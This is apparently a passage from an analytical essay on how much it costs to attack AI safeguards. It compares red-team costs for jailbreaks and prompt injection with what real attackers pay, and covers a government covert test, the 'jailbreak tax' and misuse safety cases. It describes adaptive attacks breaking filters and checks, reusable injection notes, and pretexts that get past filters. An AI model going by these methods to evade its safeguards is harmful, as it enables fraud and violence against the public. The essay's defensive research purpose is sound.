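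The rate of attacks depends in turn on the attacker's costs and gains, so a defender needs to calculate these as well as its own. Suppose that a thief can sell a company's leaked records for $2,000 and that stealing them costs $100, a cost-to-gain ratio of 0.05. In Moulton and colleagues' simulation, the company loses about $181,000 when its system faces such an attack. A control that raises the thief's cost to $3,000 brings the ratio to 1.5 and should deter anyone motivated by money. Adding $2,900 to the attacker's cost would save the company about $181,000 for each attack deterred. The return on control omits this saving because it counts only the attacks that a control blocks, not those it deters.

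A developer that counted only its own losses would spend too little on preventing jailbreaks. When somebody uses a jailbroken chatbot to defraud a stranger, the stranger loses the money, and the developer may lose nothing. Anderson described the same problem with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, an American bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had to cover the losses themselves and so spent the money where it helped.

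## Whether testers' costs predict what real attackers pay

Calculating an attack's cost-to-gain ratio requires a figure for what the attacker spends, and nearly every published figure comes from testers. Irregular treats such figures as usable estimates. After finding in tests that one successful exploit cost $224, it concluded that the challenge should be treated as practically solved. The argument for this view is that a criminal can rent the same model at the same price. The opposing view is that a measured cost applies only to the tester's method and circumstances. Timm and colleagues partly accept this about FAR.AI's leaderboard, since its dollar figures assume that the attacker already has their software.

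A tester's estimate of what an attack costs is too high if real attackers know a cheaper method, and too low if the testers had skills, tools or permissions that real attackers would have to pay for.

### Cheaper ways in

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defenses included extra instructions in the prompt, extra training, filters and hidden checks. Most original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with static attacks or weak automated searches. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

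One of the attack programs uses a language model to write eight new versions of an attack, tries them on the target, scores the results and returns some of the best to the model for revision. It can make up to 800 queries per goal. The table compares this program with a static template on prompt-injection tasks from AgentDojo.

| System | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
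|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, a hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign, a Llama 3.3 70B with training against injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The static attack failed every time on four of these seven systems, so a tester who had only that attack could not have estimated what a success costs. The search broke all four on most goals, usually within about a hundred queries. At an assumed ten cents a query, 110 queries would cost $11. The real average would be higher, because the median query counts leave out goals that the search never reached and the $11 doesn't include fees for the attacker's own model.

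The two Llama rows show why it helps to measure effort as well as success. Under the static attack, MetaSecAlign looks seven times as safe as the original Llama. The search nearly erased that difference, but it needed 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against the original. The extra training therefore made attacks more laborious, though 23 more queries would deter hardly any attackers.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, to find out whether one could break each defense at all. They don't offer these numbers as estimates of what real attackers would pay, and they leave open how much more cheaply someone could run equally strong attacks.

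Real attackers can also start from other people's work. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps notes on which prompt injections worked against which models, then uses them to attack models it hasn't attacked before. Giving the notes to a different attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, raised its success rate against GPT-4o mini from 14% to 52%. Someone who obtains such notes doesn't have to pay to compile them, so the cost of discovering an attack from scratch applies mainly to the first attacker.

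Wang, Yin and colleagues put the cost of compiling the notes at about $20, which is what they paid to query the target models. They exclude about $127 worth of use by the attacking side because they assume the user already subscribes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Part of the program | Estimated cost | Included in the $20? |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | $20 | Yes |
| Model that writes the attacks | $115 | No |
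| Model that picks relevant notes | $7 | No |
| Model that updates the notes | $5 | No |
| Total | $147 | |

Both prices can be correct, because a subscriber with unused allowance pays about $20 extra, while someone billed for every token pays about $147. Neither figure includes the researchers' time. By comparison, the paper estimates that training an attacker model by reinforcement learning can take 10,000 queries, which can cost over $100 for a target such as GPT-5, and the trained model often works poorly on other targets. Reusable notes should make the next attack cheaper, though they may save little on the first.

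### What testers don't have to pay for

Testers often get information that an outsider would have to work to get. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether a rejected attack had nearly passed. A scammer who emails somebody else's AI assistant may not learn whether the attack failed.

Their tests of MELON show how much such knowledge can matter. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Against a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details. The MELON rows in the table above are probably for the better-informed attacker. Researchers have good reason to test against an attacker who knows the defense,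 because its details can leak, but the resulting cost underestimates what an attacker without that knowledge would pay.

Most published attack costs leave out labor. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that threat models should take costs into account. They reviewed the papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning. They report that only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's work. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives much more information about monetary costs, but it also leaves out wages.

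A live system can also make each attempt harder than it is in a laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook detected spam with several layers of defense that combined machine learning with other techniques. The first layers were meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The system didn't respond immediately, so a spammer couldn't easily learn from one rejection before trying again. An attack that needs 800 quick queries with feedback after each would probably be much less effective there than against a researcher's copy of a model.

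### A covert test with ordinary accounts

A US government test in spring 2026 came closer to an attacker's circumstances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, used undercover accounts to ask Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning attacks. Testers asked two of the platforms about a bombing and two about damaging the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), each platform's safeguards responded with measures such as refusals, deletions or a suspension, but the testers got past them with common techniques and obtained a feasible plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

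Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic papers, which all failed. They then improvised, basing each message on the last answer, and this worked on all four platforms. A test using only the prewritten prompts would have given every platform a perfect score.

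GAO's 12 hours of work would cost $600 at an assumed $50 an hour, while FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,200. The figures are compatible because GAO needed one plan from each platform, while FAR.AI sought a jailbreak that works on three quarters of a domain. The two teams may also have tested different models. Someone planning a single attack needs only the kind of plan GAO sought, so the price of a universal jailbreak doesn't apply to them.

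Account bans did little to raise GAO's costs. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the undercover account, but only after the test was over. A late suspension matters less to someone who needs to make only one plan than to a fraudster who needs the same account for months.

Checking whether the plans were workable was harder than getting them. GAO did research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander. The 12-hour figure covers only the time it took to get the plans. A real attacker couldn't consult a bomb squad commander, so they would have to spend more time checking or go ahead with a plan that may be wrong. Either choice makes the attack less attractive.

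Even the number of successes is in dispute. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and told GAO that three of them, fewer than 1%, fell short of its policy. GAO judged the information as a whole, which is closer to how an attacker would use it, because someone can assemble a dangerous plan from replies that each look acceptable.

### What real attackers do

Before chatbots were common, the evidence suggested that real attackers used simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, and found no real incident in which an attacker had computed gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the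 rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

This evidence would miss an attacker who computed a very good disguise, because the detector would be confident that the page was safe and the page would never join the pile of uncertain ones. The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Still, if simple tricks work, attackers have little reason to use anything better. A laboratory that estimates only the cost of a gradient search may therefore be measuring a method that no attacker would choose.

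Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases show how criminals can avoid some of the costs that testers record. They don't give the price of a jailbreak, because AI in these cases is mainly a tool for attacking ordinary computer systems.

In one case, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. FAR.AI's formula starts with the API price of an attempt, but when the key is stolen, the victim pays that price instead of the attacker. If the provider blocks the key, the attacker loses only the stolen access.

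The report also describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until none did. The defense was ordinary security software, but the group used the same cycle of trying and revising as Nasr and colleagues. Once a group has automated this cycle, it needs little extra labor each time a defender improves.

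Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying. That fits the theory that attackers choose the easiest route, because Anthropic's weaker models were available and safeguards greatly limit how much Fable and Mythos help with cyberattacks. The finding could also mean that Anthropic missed misuse of the stronger models, or that attackers had too little time with them.

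Misuse reports also have a selection problem. Anthropic says it picked these cases because they were notable, and that they aren't typical. In separate research, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only bans with enough detail to study. Estimating an attacker's chance of getting caught would also require knowing how many attackers the company missed, so the expected penalty for an attempt remains a guess.

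### What contests reveal

Public contests let researchers watch many attackers with different skills. Nasr and colleagues held one with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, contestants tried to make an AI agent follow instructions hidden in the material it was reading. They defeated every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks on a defense called Spotlighting and 69 on MELON.

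The researchers could compare people with the search program on 29 of the scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and one beat the program while two did worse. Depending on which of them it hired, a company would have thought its system less safe or safer than the program's results suggested. The program's search also tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 queries. It failed on about nine scenarios, but at least one contestant broke each of them, so its failures don't prove that those scenarios are very expensive to break.

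Contest averages can greatly understate how skilled human attackers are. In another public contest, human attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time on average. Wang, Yin and colleagues report that their program's first attempts succeeded on 6 of 21 goals (28.6%). A human average can include beginners, and an expert may send several weak attempts just to see how the target reacts, so the gap doesn't show that a skilled person needs 28 times as many attempts.

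The number of attempts can also be a poor measure of how much work a person did. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Submission times aren't the same as hours worked, since a team may have started late. But a rule that rewards few queries encourages people to think longer before each one, while an attacker whose queries are nearly free would think less and send more.

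### Whether bounties set a market price

Schechter's proposal to measure security with a market would solve many of these problems if it worked for jailbreaks. Somebody who sells a jailbreak for $5,000 presumably expected to spend less than that finding it. The seller has already accounted for their own skills, wages and tools, so nobody else has to estimate them.

Actual prizes fall well short of this. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000, which is $500 per challenge but less than $40 per contestant, so most people can't have been working for the money. Part of that money went to $200 prizes for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and a criminal has little reason to care about length. Sponsors also decide the size of the fund in advance, so Gray Swan's $300,000 contest isn't evidence that its targets are 15 times as hard to break as those in the $20,000 contest.

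A bounty also doesn't guarantee that the seller will behave well. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Someone who finds a jailbreak could just as easily sell it and also use it, in which case the bounty is only part of what the finder earns from it.

Bounties provide rough limits on what a jailbreak costs. A company that pays $5,000 for a universal jailbreak learns that at least one person was willing to find it for that much. If nobody claims the offer, the company learns less, because skilled people may have ignored it. To get a real market price, researchers would need to see what criminals pay one another for jailbreaks that still work. That price may be zero for many jailbreaks, because people post them online for free.

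### Rankings of systems

The dollar figures are therefore poor predictions of what a particular attacker will pay. They are more reliable for comparing systems, because a system that costs testers more to break than another will probably cost real attackers more too.

Ehghaghi and colleagues provide some support for this. After Tulu 3 was trained on people's preferences, template attacks needed 41 TFLOPs to succeed on half of the requests, while a gradient search needed 521. Despite this gap, the model's four training stages ranked in the same order of difficulty under all three attacks, although the last two were barely distinguishable under the gradient search.

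Comparisons between human and automated attacks support the same conclusion. Wang, Yin and colleagues call their ranking of models "broadly consistent" with the one from the public contest, even though the success rates differed widely. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against the other three models, both without a defense and with each of seven defenses. Contestants also found GPT-5 Mini hard to attack. In one undefended challenge, fewer than 1% of their submissions worked on it, compared with 29% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

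But rankings can fail when a developer has prepared for the tester's kind of attack. MetaSecAlign was far ahead of the original Llama in the static test but barely ahead in the adaptive one. Safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with ordinary language but easier to break with a gradient search, so which version ranks higher depends on the attack. A ranking also can't separate two systems that nobody broke. It deserves some trust if several different methods find a large gap, but very little if it rests on a small gap from a single method.

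### A test with several teams

Researchers could check this by having several independent teams attack the same systems with equal budgets. Let $C_{ij}$ be what team $j$ spends to break system $i$. Then

$$\log C_{ij} = s_i + t_j + e_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is how hard the system is for everyone, $t_j$ is how slow or expensive the team is on every system, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that team and that system, including luck. An invented example shows why the last term matters most.

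| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Team 2 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Team 3 | 12 hours | 4 hours |

Teams 1 and 2 differ by a factor of four on the cost of breaking either system, but both find that B takes three times as long to break as A. Only $t_j$ differs between them, so they rank the systems the same way. Team 3 happens to know an attack that suits B, which makes $e_{ij}$ large and reverses the ranking. If most real teams resemble Teams 1 and 2, buyers can rely on the rankings but not the prices, though the rankings are unreliable too if teams like Team 3 are common.

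Each team might get 40 hours and $1,000 for model fees, with the same goals and the same rule for success. The teams should attack the systems in random order, since practice on one helps with the next, and the organizers should treat unbroken systems as censored. If two systems were equally hard to break, all five of five teams would agree by chance on which was harder with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 6\%$. With six teams the probability is 3%, so six is a sensible minimum for a single comparison.

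To test the absolute costs, the organizers could give half of the teams the usual privileges of testers and the other half only ordinary accounts, which the developer could ban. The ratio between the two groups' costs would estimate how much those privileges lower the cost of an attack. Developers could then check their records of real misuse for how many accounts and attempts each attacker they caught had used before getting a harmful answer, and compare those counts with the second group's.

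## Whether the attacker's gain can be priced

The cost-to-gain ratio also requires an estimate of the attacker's gain. This is easiest to make when the attacker wants money, because a scammer's gain is what the victims pay and a thief's is what a buyer pays for the stolen goods. For example, *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) draws on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations, and estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. A defense that added more than that to spammers' yearly costs would make the business as a whole unprofitable.

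Stolen AI models have no open market, but the thief's gain can be roughly estimated from what the theft saves. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo cites estimates that two now-old models, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, cost $78 million and nearly $200 million to train. A thief would also save on staff and infrastructure. These savings shrink quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, if computing prices stayed the same, a theft that saves $200 million today would save $100 million eight months later.

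### Small gains and large losses

The attacker's gain can be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else. Rao and Reiley put the cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the spammers' revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the revenue figure is worldwide and the cost figure covers only the United States. In another version of their paper, they say the ratio for spam is three times as high as for car theft.

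A red team that ranks attacks by how well they pay can therefore put them in the wrong order. For example, two hypothetical attacks might each earn $10,000.

| | Gift-card theft | Extortion of a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost | $1,000 | $9,500 |
| Attacker's gain | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost-to-gain ratio | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Harm to others | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Extra cost that would make it unprofitable | Over $9,000 | Over $500 |

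The ratio makes the gift-card theft look far more urgent, but the extortion does 200 times as much harm. The extortion is also much easier to deter because it is barely profitable. A defender who can add $600 to the cost of either attack should add it to the extortion.

### Attackers who don't want money

A terrorist group may want deaths or attention, and someone who harasses a former partner may want to frighten them. Economists can sometimes infer how much people value such aims from what they give up to pursue them, but there are few cases and the people in them differ enormously. A government might steal an AI model to keep up with a rival. The training costs it saves would then be a poor guide to what it would pay for the model.

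For people who jailbreak chatbots for fun, the effort is part of the reward, and a harder target may attract more of them. They may do no harm themselves, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) warns that they may find and share jailbreaks that malicious users then adopt. A hobbyist's weekend of unpaid work can save a criminal thousands of dollars in preparation. The criminal may still have to adapt the jailbreak, because Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to stop working as companies patch them.

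Even if these gains have no price, the attackers still have budgets. Someone with $3,000 can't pay $5,000 for a jailbreak, however much they want to succeed. Terrorists' budgets are often small. FFI's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a Norwegian report on 40 cells that plotted attacks, estimates that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Half of the cells were entirely self-financed, and the most common sources of money were the members' own salaries and savings. The plots date from 1994 to 2013, according to Asset Search Blog's *searching for assets used to carry out terrorist attacks* (2015).

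Suppose that safeguards add $5,000 to the cost of a plot that relies on AI. That would raise the cost of most plots in the Norwegian data by more than half. It would add only 1% to the cost of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which Levitt (2017) told Congress was about $500,000. The extra cost would stop some people but barely inconvenience a funded group. Even a poor cell might cover it, since a cell could have raised more than it spent, and two people with jobs can save $5,000 in a few months. The time they spend saving would still give the police longer to find them.

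How much harm the barrier prevents depends on which attackers cause it. In this invented example, harm is in arbitrary units.

| Attackers | Number | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm without barrier | Expected harm with $5,000 barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who can't afford $5,000 | 80 | 1% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Individuals who can | 20 | 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A funded group | 1 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
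| Total | 101 | | | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The barrier stops 79% of the attackers but prevents only 13% of the harm. However, the funded group might have managed without AI. Irregular points out that expert hackers with large resources already exist, and that the bigger change would be AI enabling many more people to carry out complex attacks. If that is right, much of the harm that AI adds comes from people with small budgets, and the barrier does more good than the 13% figure indicates.

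### The next best option

An attacker who can't afford to break one system can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses to help terrorists, they could "shop around" for one that is cheaper to break. An attacker could also download an open-weight model or read a textbook. The gain from breaking a particular system is therefore only how much more it provides than the attacker's next best option.

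Suppose a fraudster can earn $1,000 with a free open-weight model and $1,300 with a stronger closed model whose safeguards cost $400 to break. The jailbreak adds only $300 to the fraudster's earnings, so its cost-to-gain ratio is 1.33, and the fraudster would make more money with the free model. Dividing the $400 by the full $1,300 gives a ratio of 0.31, which wrongly makes the jailbreak look worthwhile. Each improvement in open-weight models reduces the gain from breaking a closed model that hasn't improved.

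In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for safety research to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact found in an encyclopedia has failed to refuse, but the uplift it provides is close to zero.

An attacker gains from a model only what he couldn't get elsewhere, but companies can use this reasoning as an excuse to leave their models poorly protected. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of causing some disaster without AI and a 5% chance with either of two models whose safeguards are equally weak. If one company fixes its model, the novice uses the other and the chance stays at 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, although the two together add four percentage points. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*,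 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe that OpenAI's safety framework uses the concept of "marginal risk" to account for other developers' behavior, and that Google DeepMind says its measures protect society only if others provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds because companies otherwise have a reason to match whoever is least careful.

Open-weight models make the problem worse because their safeguards are easy to remove. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use only through the company's service, can be above 1 for open weights, and is below 1 for restricted access. These factors are the least well supported part of their model.

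### How useful jailbroken answers are

The attacker also gains less if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), the source of the 92% figure that Gleave mentioned. Bomb recipes are hard to grade safely, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them. For some tests, they instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse the whole subject. For others, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards. They also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and potions, to check that odd wording alone wasn't causing the mistakes.

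They then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak and counted correct answers among those the model didn't refuse:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The tax, meaning the share of a model's accuracy lost under attack, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The rewriting attack PAIR cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 93.9% to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance and retraining the model to answer both reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack's success rate did not reliably predict its tax. The tax was no lower in larger Llama models, and it was not consistently higher on harder problems.

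A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax shrinks as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them hid the request in a cipher. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a careful attacker might. The table compares the weakest model with the strongest, which was allowed to reason at length.

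| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology linked to weapons | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gene cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Most of Opus's tax comes from gene cloning, and its average over the other four sets is 3.5%. Opus's tax is lower partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

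The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. PAIR rewrites the question, which may remove information that the model needs. Zhu and colleagues didn't test PAIR, and their jailbreaks put the original question into a template or cipher, from which a capable model can recover it. In the earlier study, the attacks that left the question unchanged also did the least damage. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and both teams used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

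The average also includes many jailbreaks that no longer work. Most of the 28 can't get past Anthropic's current filters. Some complex ciphers often do, but the model loses about a third of its accuracy. A prompt presented as a government biosecurity drill got past 84% of the time on two of the three models tested, with a tax of 10% to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking combined a very high success rate with almost no loss of accuracy. It automatically searches for text to put before the question so that the filter lets it through. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter, with a tax of 2% on Opus 4.6. For attacks on the best-defended models, that 2% matters more than the average for all 28 jailbreaks.

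If the attacker can recognize a correct answer, a tax of 7.7% raises the cost of getting one by only about 8%, while a tax of 92% makes it 12.5 times as expensive. But many attackers can't check whether an answer is correct, and errors accumulate over a long task. If a plan needs ten correct answers and mistakes are independent, a 7.7% tax on each cuts the chance of getting all ten by more than half, since $0.923^{10} \approx 0.45$.

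A preliminary test with agents fits this pattern. Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out open-ended biology tasks under nine jailbreaks, and its scores fell by 40% on average. But the jailbreaks were clumsily adapted from ones made for single questions, and a skilled attacker might lose less performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such a drop unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

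### Estimating harm instead of gain

Developers can avoid pricing the gain by estimating how much harm attackers will do. They would put the estimate in a *safety case*, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model can't help with serious harm or, if it can, that safeguards keep the risk low.

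Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the latter for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise expected large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The attackers it considers are novices with less than $30,000, each of whom spends over two weeks on an attempt. The developer estimates the harm as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
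2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer plots how many each person gets answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the red-teamers' hours.
4. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how much damage a success would do.
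5. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent, first with no assistant and then with an assistant that has no safeguards.
6. The developer uses the red team's results to work out how far the safeguards reduce that chance.
7. The developer subtracts the expected harm with no assistant from the expected harm with the safeguarded one, and compares the difference with the threshold.

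For each of the three situations, the expected yearly harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $f(t)$ describes how the time that novices are willing to spend is distributed, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. (The published formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, evidently a misprint.)

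Safeguards enter as a delay. If a novice could make $Q$ requests a day without safeguards, $r$ requests would take $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the novice needs a further $E(r)$ days to evade them and only then has the same chance of success:

$$p_{\text{with}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose evading the safeguards adds two months to every month of work. A novice would then need three months to get as far as they could in one month without safeguards.

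| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success, no assistant | Success, no safeguards | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 0.82% | 0.19% |

If attackers make 100 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage, the expected annual harm is $13 million without an AI assistant, $82 million with an unprotected one and $19 million with a protected one. The unprotected assistant adds $69 million and the protected one adds $6 million, so the safeguards remove 91% of the added harm.

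This calculation uses the time an attacker is willing to spend and doesn't require an estimate of what success is worth to them, so it works for a terrorist as well as a thief. Because $D$ is the harm to everyone, an attack that gains the attacker little can still count heavily. The calculation also helps a developer judge whether the safeguards took the red team long enough to evade. Six hours may be enough if the assistant saves a novice only an afternoon, but it is a negligible obstacle if the assistant saves them a year.

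The formula can give a misleading result when safeguards are strong. If evasion took nine extra months for every month of work, a novice with a year available would have about a 0.3% chance of success with the assistant, compared with 1% without it. The formula would then imply that the developer had made the world safer than it would be without the assistant. But a sensible novice would stop trying to evade the safeguards and use a textbook, so the developer should estimate the chance of success as no lower than it would be without the assistant.

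In the model, the number of attempts is also the same whether or not the assistant exists. If an easy-to-use assistant leads more people to try, the model underestimates the harm. The model covers only novices, so the funded group from the $5,000 example needs a separate argument.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

A safety case can fail suddenly if somebody posts a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, with red-teamers who may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

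Clymer and colleagues chose a response time of one month arbitrarily, then simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards to see whether a month would be quick enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to finish an attempt even with full help. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and the paper does not solve that problem.

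The hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops to what a novice could conceivably pay. A falling price is therefore still useful as a warning that novices may be able to afford jailbreaks, even though nobody has put a price on what a novice hopes to gain.

### Whether the harm estimates are any better

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. In the worked example, if the number of attempts could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 a year, the harm added by the protected assistant could range from $0.6 million to $60 million. The 91% reduction stays the same because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out. As with attack costs, the comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute figure.

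The inputs are uncertain even for cybercrime, where there is plenty of data. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly losses, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025) built nine models of cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. When nine experts estimated the inputs for one model, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

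Numerical risk estimates may still be worth publishing, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that breaking the risk into parts makes the estimate more accurate, and guesses that experts would do better if someone described the model to them and asked for the yearly risk. Nobody has enough real outcomes to settle this. Even if the commenter is right, a developer couldn't use a single overall estimate to work out how much stronger the safeguards need to be.

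Anterola and colleagues tried the same method for biological weapons as for cybercrime and concluded that the evidence is too limited to support any number. The gain from these attacks is also especially hard to price, so neither approach gives a reliable figure where the possible harm is greatest. Developers can still reduce $D$ or the chance of success by other means. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests preparing society for particular threats, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

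Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid both estimates when planning how AI companies should protect their research secrets from spies. They define five levels of attacker, up to the most capable states, and describe the security that would probably be needed against each. A company can then choose which attackers to keep out without knowing what its secrets are worth to them. It still has to decide whether the protection is worth the expense and, at the top two levels, the restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.
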